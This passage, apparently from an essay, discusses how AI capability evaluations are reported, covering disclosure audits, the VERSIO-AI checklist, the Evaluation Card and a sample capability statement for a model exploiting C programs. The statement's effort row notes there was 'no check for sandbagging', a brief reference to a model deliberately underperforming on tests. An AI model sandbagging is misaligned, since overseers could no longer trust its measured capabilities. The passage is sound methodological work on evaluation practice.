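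Some caution is warranted because a language model extracted these data, and two people who checked a sample agreed on a paper's main model only 72% of the time. Still, the gaps in disclosure are so large that moderate errors wouldn't change the conclusion. An earlier audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in leading journals found that 96.9% reported the model version, a much higher share than here, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt.

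Gringras and Salahshoor warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They didn't repeat any of the studies, so they can't tell whether a better model or regime would have reversed a result. They also tested whether papers with negative conclusions used models further behind the frontier than papers with positive conclusions did, and found no clear difference. An old model may even be the right one to test. If a hospital uses GPT-4o mini, it needs a study of that model, with the model named in the abstract.

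The index gap also leaves out how well a paper tested its model, because Epoch uses each model's best score on a benchmark. A paper that tested the leading model with a bad prompt would have a gap of zero. To show how the effects of test settings might add up, Gringras and Salahshoor start with a score of 80.8% on a coding benchmark and apply nine downgrades, including less reasoning and fewer tools, to reach 9.9%. This is only a rough illustration, since six of the nine steps are estimates and the three based on results from that benchmark also involve a change of model.

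### What a checklist should ask

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist named VERSIO-AI. It covers the exact model version, the access method, the dates of testing, any comparison group, reasoning, tools, scaffold, prompting, sampling and the number of runs. The last item is whether the conclusions fit the evidence. They want journals to reject a paper that omits any of three core items: the model version, the kind of claim its authors make (about the best models, say, or about one product) and, where relevant, whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting all three would take about two sentences.

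A separate specification of the same checklist uses the version and the evaluation date as its grounds for rejection, and Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they haven't reconciled the two specifications. Adding the date to the core list would be useful, since its absence caused much of the uncertainty in their own audit.

Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" with four questions:

1. What should a higher score mean?
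2. Do the tasks have a structure, such as different skills that different questions require?
3. Which sources of variation did the evaluators average over, and which did they hold fixed?
4. Do the conclusions survive under other plausible theories of capability?

VERSIO-AI and the card work better together than alone. Testers use VERSIO-AI mostly to record what they did, and the card to justify what they infer from it. They could complete nearly all of VERSIO-AI, reporting one prompt and one temperature in full, and still give readers no reason to expect the same result with another prompt. Answering the card's third question would expose this gap. They could also answer the card's questions thoughtfully without giving enough detail for anyone to repeat the test.

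Neither list has an item for how hard the testers searched for a good regime. The prompt they report might be the best of 50 or just the first one they thought of, and a failure means much less if they tried only one. A capability statement therefore needs a separate line for effort. For the lines on the model and regime, Carro and colleagues suggest some details that testers easily forget, such as whether they used the model through a raw programming interface or a chat assistant.

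Here is such a statement for X in the attacker's regime, beside the claim "X can find security flaws in software":

| | Bare claim | Capability statement |
|---|---|---|
| Model | X | X, version of 1 September 2026, through the developer's programming interface |
| Tasks | Software | 200 C programs of 1,000 to 5,000 lines, each with one known flaw, none used in choosing the regime |
| Regime | – | Reasoning at its highest setting, a debugger, 20 attempts, 50 million tokens per task in total; solved if any attempt produces a working exploit |
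| Effort | – | Two engineers, six weeks, 50 prompts and three scaffolds; no fine-tuning; no check for sandbagging |
| Result | "Can" | 128 of 200 solved (64%) |
| Uncertainty | – | 57% to 71% for similar programs under this regime (95% interval); untried methods could raise the figure |

An abstract has no room for the whole table, but one sentence can state the most important parts: "Given 20 attempts and a debugger, X exploited 64% of 200 unfamiliar C programs, with the best of 50 prompts." A buyer would still need a separate statement for the product, with the 22% in its result line.
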